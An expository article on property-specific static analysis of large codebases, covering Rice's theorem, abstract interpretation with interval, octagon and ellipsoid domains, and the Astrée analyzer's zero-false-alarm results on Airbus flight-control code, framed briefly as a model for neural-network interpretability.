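# Property-specific static analysis of large codebases and its use as a model for interpretability

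## What a static analyzer is and why it must sometimes be wrong

A static analyzer is a program that draws conclusions about another program from its code, without running it. Compilers use static analysis to produce faster code. Engineers use it to look for errors in code bases of hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, such as the flight-control software of an airliner. An analyzer that handles code on this scale checks a few properties rather than trying to work out everything the program does. A property is a precise statement about all runs of a program, such as "no division by zero ever occurs".

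AI researchers are interested in static analyzers because these tools can check code for a chosen property even when no one person fully understands the code. Nobody fully understands a large neural network either, and checking it for one property might be easier than enumerative safety. Enumerative safety is the hope of showing that a network is safe by listing all its features (roughly, the concepts it represents internally) and checking that none is dangerous.

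### Testing and static analysis

The usual way to look for errors is to run the program on chosen inputs. Each test covers only one run, and there are nearly always too many possible runs to try. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. Testing can therefore prove that a program has an error but not that none remain, as Møller and Schwartzbach note in *Static Program Analysis*.

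A static analyzer works from the text of a program, so it can follow branches that no test has taken. *Introduction to Program Analysis* (Padhye, 2025), a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture slides, gives an example from a Linux disk driver. One function in the driver switches off interrupts (signals that devices send when they need the processor to respond), takes a buffer from a pool, switches interrupts back on and returns. If the pool is empty, the function returns early and interrupts stay off. A test finds this bug only if it happens to empty the pool. The static check needs only two states, "enabled" and "disabled", along with rules for the instructions that switch between them and a rule that no path may end in "disabled". The analyzer applies these rules to each path through the function and reports the early return, without using any information about what the driver is for.

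Full functional correctness is a much stronger requirement because the program must do what it should on every input. To prove it, someone must first write down formally what the program should do. Checking for run-time errors doesn't require this step, because the rules of the programming language already determine most of what counts as one. A run-time error is an operation with undefined or forbidden results, such as an out-of-bounds array access, an overflow or a division by zero. Cousot (2007) describes the specification that no execution may lead to a run-time error as implicit. A program can meet this specification without doing what it should. For example, a flight-control program that ignored the pilot and always output zero could pass the check.

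### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. The manufacturer had carried this software over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. That number, the "horizontal bias", depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.

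About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the number no longer fitted. The back-up unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran identical code, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer then swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. The routine that contained the conversion served no purpose after lift-off. Miné (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on static analysis, puts the cost at more than $370 million.

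The property at stake was that every conversion receives a value that fits. This is narrow enough to investigate without understanding the whole flight program, and the engineers had investigated it. Their analysis found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent. They had reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but they were wrong about the horizontal bias. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this reasoning, and no test had put the unit through the Ariane 5 trajectory.

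A static analyzer might not have saved the rocket. It would probably have flagged the conversion, but the engineers already had that warning and had dismissed it. An analyzer could have added a computed range for the variable, but only if somebody had supplied the right flight data. The board also partly blamed the rule that any software exception must shut the processor down. Still, it recommended verifying the range of values of every internal variable in the flight software, a task suited to static analysis. According to Miné, the accident led to the first large-scale static analysis of code, with a tool named PolySpace Verifier.

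### Rice's theorem

No program can compute these ranges exactly for all code. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on how a program behaves and not on how it is written. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

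The proof leans on an older result. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program `p` and input `i`, whether `p` eventually stops when it runs on `i`. Now suppose that someone has written a perfect checker for division by zero, one that always finishes and is always right. Padhye shows how to turn it into a solution of the halting problem. Given any `p` and `i`, write this small program:

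```c
int silly() {
    p(i);
    return 5 / 0;
}
```

If `p` stops on `i`, execution reaches the last line and divides by zero. If `p` runs forever, execution never gets there. The checker's verdict on `silly` therefore reveals whether `p` stops, and the checker reaches that verdict without running anything. Turing proved that no such procedure exists, so the perfect checker cannot exist either. (The argument assumes that `p` contains no divisions of its own. That costs nothing, since a program can always divide by repeated subtraction, and the halting problem is just as unsolvable for programs written that way.)

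The same argument works for properties of a program's behavior other than division by zero. Suppose a program that never stops lacks the property, and let `b` be a program that has it. (If a program that never stops has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.) We can build a program that first runs `p` on `i` and then behaves like `b`. This program has the property exactly when `p` stops on `i`, so a perfect checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

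Many analyzers return a description of a program's behavior, such as a range for each variable, instead of a yes or no. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) extended the theorem to these analyzers. An analyzer can always give the strongest true description available only if its descriptions are trivial, meaning that each one fits either every program or none.

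Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all their states. This helps very little, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

### What an analyzer has to give up

Suppose an analyzer accepts every program, always finishes, and answers either "error possible" or "no error". By Rice's theorem, some of its answers are wrong. Infinitely many must be wrong, because its makers could fix a finite number of mistakes with a list of corrections and would then have the perfect analyzer that the theorem rules out. Each wrong answer is either a false alarm, which is a reported error that cannot occur in any real run, or a missed bug, which is a real error of the checked kind that the analyzer does not report. Many authors call these false positives and false negatives.

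An analyzer can avoid both kinds of mistake only by dropping one of the other suppositions. It may fail to finish on some programs. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* lists this and the two kinds of mistake as the possible concessions for automatic tools. An analyzer may also accept only a restricted class of programs, which *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (Wellesley College, 2007) includes among the practical responses to the theorem. Or it may give up automation and let a person supply part of the proof. Real tools combine these concessions. Astrée, which proved Airbus flight-control code free of run-time errors, accepts only C programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and can still raise false alarms.

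The theorem rules out an analyzer that is right about all programs, but it does not rule out one that is right about every program its users care about. Cousot notes that industry already uses analyzers with very few or no false alarms on specific families of programs.

A short C function is enough to show all four possible outcomes. Assume that callers may pass any two integers.

```c
int f(int x, int y) {
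    int is_zero = (x == 0);
    int a = 0;
    if (!is_zero)
        a = 100 / x;
    return a + 100 / y;
}
```

The first division is safe, because the program reaches it only when `x` is not zero. The second fails whenever `y` is zero.

| | Analyzer reports an error | Analyzer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| `100 / x` (cannot fail) | false alarm | correct silence |
| `100 / y` (fails when `y` is 0) | true report | missed bug |

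An analyzer that keeps a separate range for each variable raises the false alarm. It records that `is_zero` is 0 inside the branch, but it cannot record what this implies about `x`, so its range for `x` still includes zero. The first division follows an example in the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, where Astrée gives no warning because it tracks the relationship between the two variables. A tool that reports only errors for which it finds positive evidence would miss the bug, because nothing in the function suggests that anyone would pass zero for `y`.

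Other false alarms occur because the analyzer lacks facts that are not in the code. In *Astrée*, Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues describe a program that reads the position of a switch and stores it in a smaller integer type. The analyzer, also called Astrée, warns that the value may not fit. If the physical switch has only eight positions, the warning is a false alarm, and the engineer can silence it by declaring that the input lies between 0 and 7. The same kind of conversion failed on Ariane 5, whose engineers had also relied on assumptions about the range of the input. The declaration depends on the engineer's knowledge of the hardware, and Kästner and colleagues warn that someone must check it again whenever the program changes.

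### "Sound" and the kinds of tool

The literature uses the words "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Smaragdakis explains why in *From Soundiness to Soundness*. An analysis is sound if all its claims are true, and complete if its claims include every true claim of that kind. But the kind of claim depends on the tool. A verifier's claim is that a program has no errors, so a verifier is sound if it misses no bugs. A bug-finder's claims are that certain errors are real, so a bug-finder is sound if it raises no false alarms. The meanings of "complete" are swapped in the same way, so a sound verifier is a complete bug-finder.

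From here on, "sound" has only the first meaning. An analyzer is sound if, given its stated assumptions, it never passes a program that can violate the checked property. Saying whether a tool raises false alarms is clearer than calling it "complete". Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An analyzer that flagged every division in every program would be sound about division by zero, but useless. Somebody has to investigate each false alarm, and even one per hundred operations means a thousand in a program with 100,000 operations, according to the École Normale Supérieure.

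Static tools differ mainly in what a programmer can conclude when they report nothing. Linters, or style checkers, look for departures from coding rules. Most of them have no model of what the program does when it runs, so a clean result is little evidence about its behavior. Type checkers do give a guarantee, but a coarse one. An expression can have the type "integer" and still divide by zero, as Cousot, Cousot and colleagues point out in *Varieties of Static Analyzers*. Sound analyzers such as Astrée cover every run, so a clean result amounts to a proof that the checked errors cannot occur, as long as the assumptions hold. Bug-finders such as Coverity and Facebook's Infer aim to report many real errors but don't guarantee finding them all. Which kind suits a project depends partly on who has to be convinced. The certification standards for avionics software require such tools to be sound,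 while Infer's developers, who have no certifier to satisfy, put speed first, as Miné observes.

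## How over-approximation proves that an error cannot occur

A sound analyzer can prove that an error cannot occur by computing a set that is certain to contain every value a variable can take, even if the set also contains other values. If no value in the set causes the error, no real value does either. Suppose an index into a 100-element array only takes the values 3, 17 and 42. An analyzer that establishes only that the index lies between 0 and 99 has still proved that every access is in bounds. The range from 0 to 99 is an over-approximation, a description that covers every possible behavior of the program and perhaps some impossible ones.

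Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot built a general theory on this idea in a 1977 paper and called it abstract interpretation. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The Cousots defined mathematically what a program does and treated each analysis as a coarser version of that definition, which makes it possible to prove that the analysis is consistent with the program's real behavior. They also showed that several existing analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated were instances of the same scheme.

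### States and descriptions

A concrete state is a snapshot of the program's memory that gives each variable one value. The program may reach the same line in many states, depending on the inputs and on how many times each loop has run. Ideally, one would show that a line is safe by checking all of these states, but the set is usually too large to store and often impossible to compute.

The analyzer stores a description of the set instead. An abstract domain consists of the descriptions an analyzer can express and the operations for computing with them. In the interval domain, a description gives each variable a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite. A concretization function, γ, maps a description to the set of all concrete program states that fit it, as Miné explains in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (2017). For a single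 integer variable, γ([0, 2]) is the set {0, 1, 2}.

A description D is sound for a set of states S if S ⊆ γ(D), meaning that every state in S fits D. If a variable can only be 0 or 2, then [0, 2] is the tightest sound interval, although it includes the impossible value 1. The interval [0, 1] is unsound because it leaves out 2.

### One statement at a time

For each kind of statement, the analyzer has a transfer function, which turns the description before the statement into a description after it. Let f be the real effect of a statement, taking a set of states to the set of states that can result, and let f# be the analyzer's transfer function. The soundness condition is that, for every description D,

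f(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(f#(D)).

If we run the statement on every state that fits D, every result must fit the description that the analyzer computes.

In interval arithmetic, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their difference is [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference comes from subtracting the largest second number from the smallest first number. Tests also have transfer functions. If an integer `i` lies in [0, 250], the test `i < 100` narrows the interval to [0, 99] on the branch where the test succeeds and to [100, 250] where it fails.

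Where two branches meet again, the analyzer uses an operation called the join to produce one description that covers the states arriving from both. For intervals, the join takes the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds, so [0, 0] joined with [2, 2] gives [0, 2].

These local guarantees add up to a guarantee about the whole program. Suppose that a statement with effect g follows the statement with effect f, and that both transfer functions are sound. Then

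g(f(γ(D))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(D))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(D))).

The first inclusion holds because f# is sound and running g on more states can never produce fewer results. The second holds because g# is sound on the description f#(D). Applying f# and then g# is therefore sound for the two statements in sequence. Repeating this step extends the result to a sequence of any length, and the join extends it to branches.

The designers of an analyzer have to prove one rule for each kind of statement in the language. They do this once, and the guarantee covers programs of any size.

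### A loop that fills an array

Loops need a further argument, because execution can return to the same point any number of times. This program sets every element of an array to zero:

```c
int a[100];
int i = 0;
while (i < 100) {
    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyzer looks for a loop invariant, which is a description of `i` that holds on every visit to the loop head, the point just before the test. To confirm a candidate, the analyzer checks that the candidate holds on entry and that a pass through the loop from any state where it holds leads only to states where it still holds. By induction on the number of passes, the candidate then holds on every visit.

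The search for an invariant takes three rounds:

| Round | At the loop head | In the body, after the test | After `i = i + 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| 2, after widening | [0, +∞) | [0, 99] | [1, 100] |
| 3, after narrowing | [0, 100] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] |

In the first round, `i` enters the loop as 0 and comes back as 1. The join of [0, 0] and [1, 1] is [0, 1], so the upper bound has gone up. The analyzer now applies widening, which substitutes infinity for a bound that is still changing. This gives [0, +∞).

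In the second round, the test cuts [0, +∞) down to [0, 99], and adding one gives [1, 100]. Joining this with the entry value gives [0, 100], which lies inside [0, +∞), so [0, +∞) is a loop invariant. The program accesses the array only in the loop body, where `i` lies in [0, 99], so every access is in bounds.

The invariant [0, +∞) is true but loose. The second round has already produced the tighter interval [0, 100], which is also sound. Every real visit to the loop head is either the first or follows a pass through the loop from an earlier visit, and [0, 100] covers both cases. Narrowing uses this interval to replace the infinite bound with 100.

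The accesses in the loop body didn't need narrowing, since the test had already bounded `i` there. After the loop, narrowing tightens the analyzer's range for `i` from [100, +∞) to exactly 100. If the next line were `a[i - 1] = 1`, which writes to the last element, the looser range would cause a false alarm.

### Why the analyzer has to extrapolate

Without widening, the interval at the loop head would grow by one in each round and settle at [0, 100] only after 101 rounds. A loop that counted to a million would take about a million rounds. With widening, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the limit.

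The plain method sometimes never finishes, even on a program that does. Miné gives the example of a loop that adds 1 to both `A` and `B` as long as `A` is below 100. The loop's test limits the interval for `A`, but no test limits `B`, so its interval keeps growing to [0, 101], [0, 102] and beyond, although the real loop stops after 100 passes. Widening ends this growth by moving the upper bound of `B` to infinity. Each variable has only two bounds, and each bound can make this jump only once, so the analysis must end.

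Widening is a form of extrapolation. After seeing a bound rise from 0 to 1, the analyzer guesses that it rises forever, and accepts the guess only if another pass adds no new states. This check makes the extrapolation safe, even though generalizing from so few observations is normally unreliable, as Miné points out. If no useful bound passes the check, the analyzer can fall back on (−∞, +∞), which is always true. Until the check succeeds, the intermediate results may be unsound. For example, the first row of the table covers only one of the 101 values that `i` takes at the loop head. The analyzer therefore can't stop widening early, but it can stop narrowing at any time because narrowing starts from a sound result and keeps it sound.

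Narrowing doesn't always recover the precision lost by widening. In another of Miné's examples, `X` starts at 40 and the loop subtracts 1 while `X` is not 0. After one pass the lower bound drops to 39, so widening gives (−∞, 40]. The test `X != 0` removes only 0 from inside this range. An interval cannot represent that gap, so narrowing does not improve the bound.

The analyzer can fix this by trying some chosen thresholds before it widens a bound to infinity. With 0 as a threshold, widening stops at [0, 40]. Zero is now an endpoint, so the test can remove it, leaving [1, 40]. Subtracting 1 gives [0, 39], which fits inside [0, 40], and the analyzer has found the best invariant. Analyzers choose thresholds by rules of thumb, such as using the declared sizes of arrays.

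### False alarms and relations between variables

Suppose that `x` is an integer between 0 and 10 when the program reaches these lines:

```c
int y = x;
int z = 100 / (x - y + 1);
```

The divisor is always 1. In the interval domain, however, both `x` and `y` have the range [0, 10], so `x - y` has the range [−10, 10] and the divisor has the range [−9, 11]. This range includes zero, so the analyzer reports a possible division by zero.

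The analyzer raised a false alarm because, at the assignment, it recorded the range of `y` but not the fact that `y` equals `x`. Only 11 pairs of values can occur, from (0, 0) to (10, 10), but the two intervals admit all 121 combinations. In 10 of the impossible pairs, `y` is one more than `x`, which makes the divisor zero and triggers the alarm.

A domain that describes each variable separately, as intervals do, is non-relational. A relational domain can also express facts that link variables. One of the oldest, which Michael Karr introduced in 1976, stores linear equations. After the assignment, it holds the equation x − y = 0, which implies that the divisor is 1. The analyzer therefore proves the division safe and no longer raises the alarm.

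An analysis may need to track relations between variables even when the property it checks concerns only one. Miné describes a loop in which `I` starts at 1, `X` starts at 0, and both increase by 1 on each pass while `I` is at most 1000. An interval analysis bounds `I`, because the loop test constrains it, but only places `X` in [0, +∞). An analysis with a relational domain finds that I = X + 1 at the loop head, so it can use the bound on `I` to bound `X`.

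Relational domains require more computation. The polyhedron domain can express any linear inequality between variables. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) say that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. They chose the octagon domain, which relates variables two at a time and requires less computation, but they could still apply it only to small groups of variables.

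Some false alarms are easier to remove. Blanchet and colleagues consider the expression `X - 0.2*X` with `X` in [0, 1]. The interval rules give [0, 1] − [0, 0.2] = [−0.2, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.8]. To reach −0.2, the first `X` would have to be 0 and the second 1, which is impossible because they are the same variable. Their analyzer, Astrée, first simplifies the expression to `0.8*X`, and the interval rules then give the correct range. If the program then took the square root of the result, the simplification would prevent a false alarm about negative numbers.

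The simplification needs a separate soundness argument, because ordinary algebra can fail for floating-point numbers. The École Normale Supérieure gives an example program that adds 1 to 1,125,899,973,951,488, separately subtracts 1 from it, stores both results in single precision and takes the difference. Algebra gives 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. Astrée therefore has to allow for rounding errors when it rewrites an expression.

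An analyzer can also investigate an alarm by working backward from it. In Miné's example, a program divides `x` by its absolute value on a branch it takes only when `x` is not 0. Intervals cannot express "from −10 to 10 except 0", so the analyzer reports a possible division by zero. It then assumes that the divisor was 0 and works out what must have been true earlier. `x` must have been 0, but then the program would have taken the other branch, so the alarm is false. The analyzer has shown this without a domain more expressive than intervals.

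Some loss of precision is hard to avoid, because precision doesn't compose the way soundness does. For example, if a program doubles an integer that is 0 or 1 and keeps only results that are at most 1, the result is always 0. The interval domain goes from [0, 1] to [0, 2] and back to [0, 1], so it still admits 1. Each step gives the tightest possible interval for its input, but [0, 2] includes 1, which is not the double of any integer, and the test doesn't remove it. Such impossible values can enter at many points in a long program.

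### From "no alarm" to "no error"

Let P be the set of states that real runs of the program can reach, A the set of states that the analyzer's descriptions allow, and S the set of states free of the errors in question. If P ⊆ A and A ⊆ S, then P ⊆ S, so no real run reaches an error. If A is not contained in S, the analyzer raises an alarm, but P may still be contained in S, in which case the alarm is false.

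The analyzer establishes A ⊆ S by comparing the two sets directly. In the array example, it checks that the computed range [0, 99] lies within the legal indices. This check is elementary mathematics, but people decide which errors S excludes.

The claim that P ⊆ A is also partly mathematical. It relies on the soundness of each transfer function, the proof that sound steps compose, and the check that confirms a loop invariant. One can prove all of these on paper, and no fact about a particular computer or aircraft could overturn them.

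But the proof assumes a definition of what each statement does. Miné warns that if this definition doesn't match the program's actual behavior, the analysis may be wrong. For example, the rule for adding intervals is correct for whole numbers of unlimited size, but a 32-bit integer has a largest value, and the definition must specify what happens when a program adds 1 to it. The official definition of C is in English, so turning it into mathematics takes some interpretation.

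Another factual premise is that inputs stay within their declared ranges, such as 0 to 7 for the eight-position switch. Users can set these ranges in a configuration file (Cousot 2007, *Proving the Absence of Run-Time Errors in Safety-Critical Avionics Code*). Blanchet and colleagues specified ranges for a few hardware registers. They also set a maximum running time, because a program that ran forever could overflow its event counters. If a sensor delivers a value outside its declared range, the proof doesn't cover that run.

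The analyzer is also a program and may contain bugs. A wrong sign in its code for subtraction could make it pass a faulty program, even if the subtraction rule itself is sound.

Finally, "no alarm" has to mean no alarm anywhere in the program. After reporting a possible error, Astrée continues with only those results that are not erroneous, as Blanchet and colleagues explain. Suppose that `n` is a 32-bit integer that may have any value from 0 up, and that `a` has 100 elements:

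```c
n = n + 1;         /* alarm: possible overflow */
a[n % 100] = 0;    /* no alarm */
```

An analyzer that follows this policy discards the overflow and continues with `n` between 1 and 2,147,483,647. The remainder then lies between 0 and 99, so the analyzer raises no alarm on the second line. But on many machines the overflowing sum wraps around to −2,147,483,648, the remainder is −48, and the program writes outside the array. An engineer who dismisses the first alarm as harmless can therefore no longer rely on the proof that the second line is safe.

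## How Astrée reached zero false alarms on Airbus flight-control code

Astrée has proved large flight-control programs free of run-time errors without raising any false alarms. Its designers achieved this precision by building the analyzer for one family of programs. When Astrée described a kind of calculation in those programs too loosely, they added a more precise way to describe it. Astrée is still sound on other sequential C programs that it accepts, but it may raise many false alarms on them.

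The project began in 2001 at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Mauborgne (2014), in *ASTRÉE: Abstract Interpretation in Practice*, recalls that Airbus was then planning a big new airplane that would rely more on software for its control, and that the cost of testing that software had become a problem.

### The programs and the cost of a false alarm

General-purpose sound analyzers of the time typically left 5 to 15 percent of the operations they checked unproven. That is acceptable in a compiler, which can keep a run-time check wherever it cannot prove the check unnecessary. In verification, someone has to investigate each unproven operation as an alarm, and Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5 percent alarm rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to investigate. Their main program had over 100,000 operations that might fail, so 5 percent would mean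 at least 5,000 alarms. At an hour each, that is about three years of work for one engineer. The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas point out in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the work is also error-prone. A proof therefore becomes less trustworthy with each alarm that a person dismisses by hand.

The programs in Astrée's family control physical systems such as aircraft. They all have the same outline:

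```
initialize the state variables
loop forever
    read the inputs
    compute the outputs and the new state
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

Control engineers draw most of the program as block diagrams, which a tool translates into C. The tool builds the code from a few dozen macros, most of them under ten lines, which it repeats with different variables. The programs have no recursion, dynamic memory allocation or concurrency. Without recursion, Astrée can analyze a function separately at every call, using the values at that call. Without dynamic allocation, it can list all the memory locations in advance.

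Other features of the family make analysis harder. The number of global variables grows with the length of the code and reached about 10,000 in the main program. Most of the arithmetic is in floating point, so rounding errors can build up over hours of flight. The main loop also links nearly all the variables to one another, so an analyzer cannot split the program into pieces and analyze each one alone (Cousot et al., 2009, *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?*).

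### Removing alarms by their cause

The designers started with a simpler analyzer and a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error. They presumed that every alarm on this program was false, and traced sample alarms back to where the analyzer had lost information. Sometimes sharpening a transfer function or changing the widening fixed the problem. If no existing domain could express the missing fact, they designed a new one. A single loose range can cause alarms in all the code that depends on it, so one fix typically removed dozens of alarms and sometimes hundreds. Although they presumed the alarms were false, each new domain had to be sound, so a real error would still have raised an alarm.

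Event counters caused many of the early alarms, because interval analysis could not use the maximum running time to show that they never overflow. A counter rises at most once per clock tick, so the clocked domain adds a hidden variable, `clock`, to count ticks. For each variable `x`, it stores ranges for `x`, `x - clock` and `x + clock`. If a counter starts at 0, `x - clock` never exceeds 0. Airbus has used a limit of 3,600,000 ticks, which is ten hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds. The counter therefore cannot exceed 3.6 million, well within the 32-bit integer limit of about 2.1 billion.

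The designers later replaced this domain with one that also bounds the drift from rounding errors. In *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues give the example of a variable that would stay between −20 and 20 in exact arithmetic. Rounding could enlarge it by a factor of up to about 1.00000012 per tick, so over 3,600,000 ticks the bound grows to 30.7, which is still harmless.

Other alarms came from variables that approach a limit. Suppose that `X` starts at 0 and each pass through the loop replaces it with `0.9*X + 10`. `X` approaches 100, and [0, M] is a loop invariant for every M ≥ 100, because 0.9M + 10 is then at most M. Widening with thresholds can therefore bound `X` without finding the exact limit. Each of Astrée's thresholds is a fixed multiple of the previous one, and any threshold of at least 100 works here.

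The timing of widening also mattered. In an example from Cousot and colleagues' 2009 paper, some passes set `X` to `Y + 2` and every pass sets `Y` to `0.99*X + 3`. The true upper limits are 500 for `X` and 498 for `Y`. If the analyzer widens in every round, raising the limit on one variable makes the other unstable, and both limits rise through the thresholds to infinity. The designers first tried postponing widening whenever some variable had just become stable, which worked on small programs but not on large ones, where some variable becomes stable in nearly every round. They then gave each stored fact its own countdown to widening. With powers of ten as thresholds, Astrée now stops at 1,002 for `X` and 1,000 for `Y`.

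Octagons removed alarms that depended on relations between variables. One common component, a rate limiter, makes an output `Y` follow an input `X` but limits the change in `Y` to at most `D` per tick. In this example, `X` lies between −128 and 128, and `D` lies between 0 and 16. The program stores the old output in `S` and the difference `X - S` in `R`. If `R` is at least `D`, it sets `Y` to `S + D`. Interval analysis raises the upper bound of `Y` by as much as 16 on every pass, so no finite bound is stable.

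An octagon consists of constraints of the form `±x ± y ≤ c`. It cannot express `R = X − S`, which involves three variables, but the analyzer can derive that `R + S` lies between −128 and 128. The program adds `D` to `S` only when `R` is at least `D`, and therefore not negative, so `S` is at most 128 and `S + D` is at most 144. Any threshold from 144 up therefore gives a stable bound. Astrée reports a range from −261 to 261, which is about twice the true range but far from overflowing.

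The work needed for an octagon grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a single operation on 10,000 variables takes on the order of a trillion steps. Astrée instead builds many small octagons, each for a pack of variables that appear together in simple assignments and tests within a block of the program. In the main program, Blanchet and colleagues counted 2,600 packs with an average of four variables each, but only 400 of them improved the result. Reusing the list of helpful packs from an earlier run cut the analysis time from 100 minutes to 40. A user can safely reuse the list after changing the program, because leaving out a pack can only reduce precision.

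Boolean variables caused another group of alarms. The generated code often stores the result of a test in a Boolean and checks it much later, as the function with `is_zero` did in the first section, whereas a human programmer would usually act on the result at once. Astrée handles this with decision trees, which keep a separate range for a numerical variable under each combination of values of a few Booleans. The first version allowed four Booleans per tree and removed dozens of false alarms. A looser rule for choosing the Booleans removed more, but it produced trees with up to 36 of them, or about 69 billion combinations. The designers then limited each tree to three Booleans.

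Trace partitioning also keeps cases apart, but for the whole description of memory. After an `if`, the analyzer keeps the descriptions from the two branches separate and joins them later. This removes alarms in code where the values of many variables depend on which branch the program took. Because trace partitioning duplicates the whole description, Astrée uses it only over short stretches of code.

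### An ellipse for a digital filter

None of these domains could bound the output of a digital filter, a component that smooths a signal by combining new input with its own last two outputs. Flight-control programs contain chains of filters, so an output range that is too wide for one filter causes false overflow alarms in the next.

Let X be the latest output, Y the output before it, and t a term that depends on the input. On each pass, the program computes

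X′ = aX − bY + t,

and then moves the old X into Y and X′ into X. Take a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and t between −1 and 1, with X and Y starting at 0.

Interval analysis takes the worst case for each term separately, so its limits on |X| grow from 1 to 2.5, 5.45, 10.9 and 21.2, and continue to nearly double at each step. Thresholds don't help because no interval from −M to M is stable. Y takes the old values of X, so a stable interval would require 1.5M + 0.7M + 1 ≤ M, which is false for every positive M. The analyzer therefore concludes that X could have any value, although |X| never exceeds about 9.3.

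The worst case for the intervals is X = M together with Y = −M. The filter cannot swing that far in a single tick, but two separate intervals cannot express this. Cousot and colleagues (2005) explain the problem by plotting X and Y as a point in the plane. Each pass rotates the region of possible points and shrinks it a little. If the region is a box or an octagon, some corner then sticks out of the original shape. An ellipse with the right proportions stays inside its original outline.

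To find the ellipse, define Q = X² − aXY + bY². Suppose first that t = 0. Putting the new values, aX − bY and X, into Q gives

(aX − bY)² − a(aX − bY)X + bX² = b(X² − aXY + bY²).

Each pass therefore multiplies Q by b, and √Q by √b, which is about 0.837. Because a² is less than 4b, √Q behaves like a distance from the origin. Adding t moves the point by a distance of |t|, which is at most 1. So if √Q is at most r before a pass, it is at most 0.837r + 1 afterwards, which is no greater than r if r is at least 1/(1 − √0.7), or about 6.12.

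Squaring 6.12 gives about 37.5, so the filter preserves the condition

X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² ≤ 37.5.

The starting point satisfies the condition, so the condition is a loop invariant. On this ellipse, the largest possible |X| is 2√(bk/(4b − a²)), which is about 13.8 with k = 37.5. This bound is looser than the true limit of 9.3, but it rules out an overflow.

Blanchet and colleagues state the general form of this result as a proposition in their paper. The ellipsoid domain applies it automatically wherever the code matches the pattern. The domain also allows for rounding, which in this example raises k by less than 0.001 in single precision.

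Real filters also have a reset branch that gives X and Y new values, which the ellipse must cover too. Suppose a reset can set both variables to anything between −10 and 10. If the analyzer has only the two intervals, it must allow for X = 10 and Y = −10, where Q is 320, and the bound on |X| rises to about 40. If it can also establish that the reset makes X and Y equal, then Q = (1 − a + b)X², which is at most 20. The original ellipse already covers this, so the bound stays at 13.8. A separate domain in Astrée tracks which variables are equal, and the filter domain uses its results.

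Even if an engineer had supplied the correct interval for X, an analyzer that works only with intervals could not have confirmed it, because that interval is not stable from one pass to the next.

### From 1,200 alarms to none

The main program in Blanchet and colleagues' 2003 study had 132,000 lines of C. The analyzer they started from raised 1,200 false alarms on it. Their refinements cut this to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, says that in the same year the tool proved that 132,000 lines of primary flight-control software for an Airbus model had no run-time errors. By 2005, Astrée's designers reported no false alarms on programs of up to 400,000 lines.

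Building the analyzer took four or five people about seven years, or roughly 30 person-years. Checking the alarms on one program by hand would probably have taken less work. The effort makes sense because Airbus can run the same analyzer on every new version of a program and on other programs in the same family.

These results came from the people who had built Astrée to suit the programs. *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (Delmas and Souyris, 2007) describes Airbus engineers' own use of the tool. Their control program had about 200,000 lines after preprocessing and more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms.

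To find what caused the alarms, the engineers followed the computed ranges backward through the program until they found a sudden jump. One jump occurred at a macro named `SYNC`. The input to one copy of the macro was between about −5,000 and 6,700, but Astrée computed a range of −1 million to 1.4 million for the result. After a second copy, the range covered every number the floating-point type can hold. No existing option could fix this, so the engineers sent a small example to Astrée's developers, who found that the analyzer was widening too often for this code and added an option to change the frequency. Widening half as often removed all the `SYNC` alarms and left 327 others.

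Many of the others involved a function that interpolates between entries in a table, dividing by the difference between two neighboring entries. Suppose the table contains 0, 10, 25 and 45. If the analyzer doesn't know which pair the function is using, the lower entry can be anything from 0 to 25 and the upper one anything from 10 to 45. The computed difference then ranges from −15 to 45, which includes zero. The engineers inserted a directive that made Astrée use trace partitioning to analyze each position in the table separately. In the example, the differences are then 10, 15 and 20, so the division is safe. On the real program, the directive left only 11 alarms, partly because many later calculations had used the function's results.

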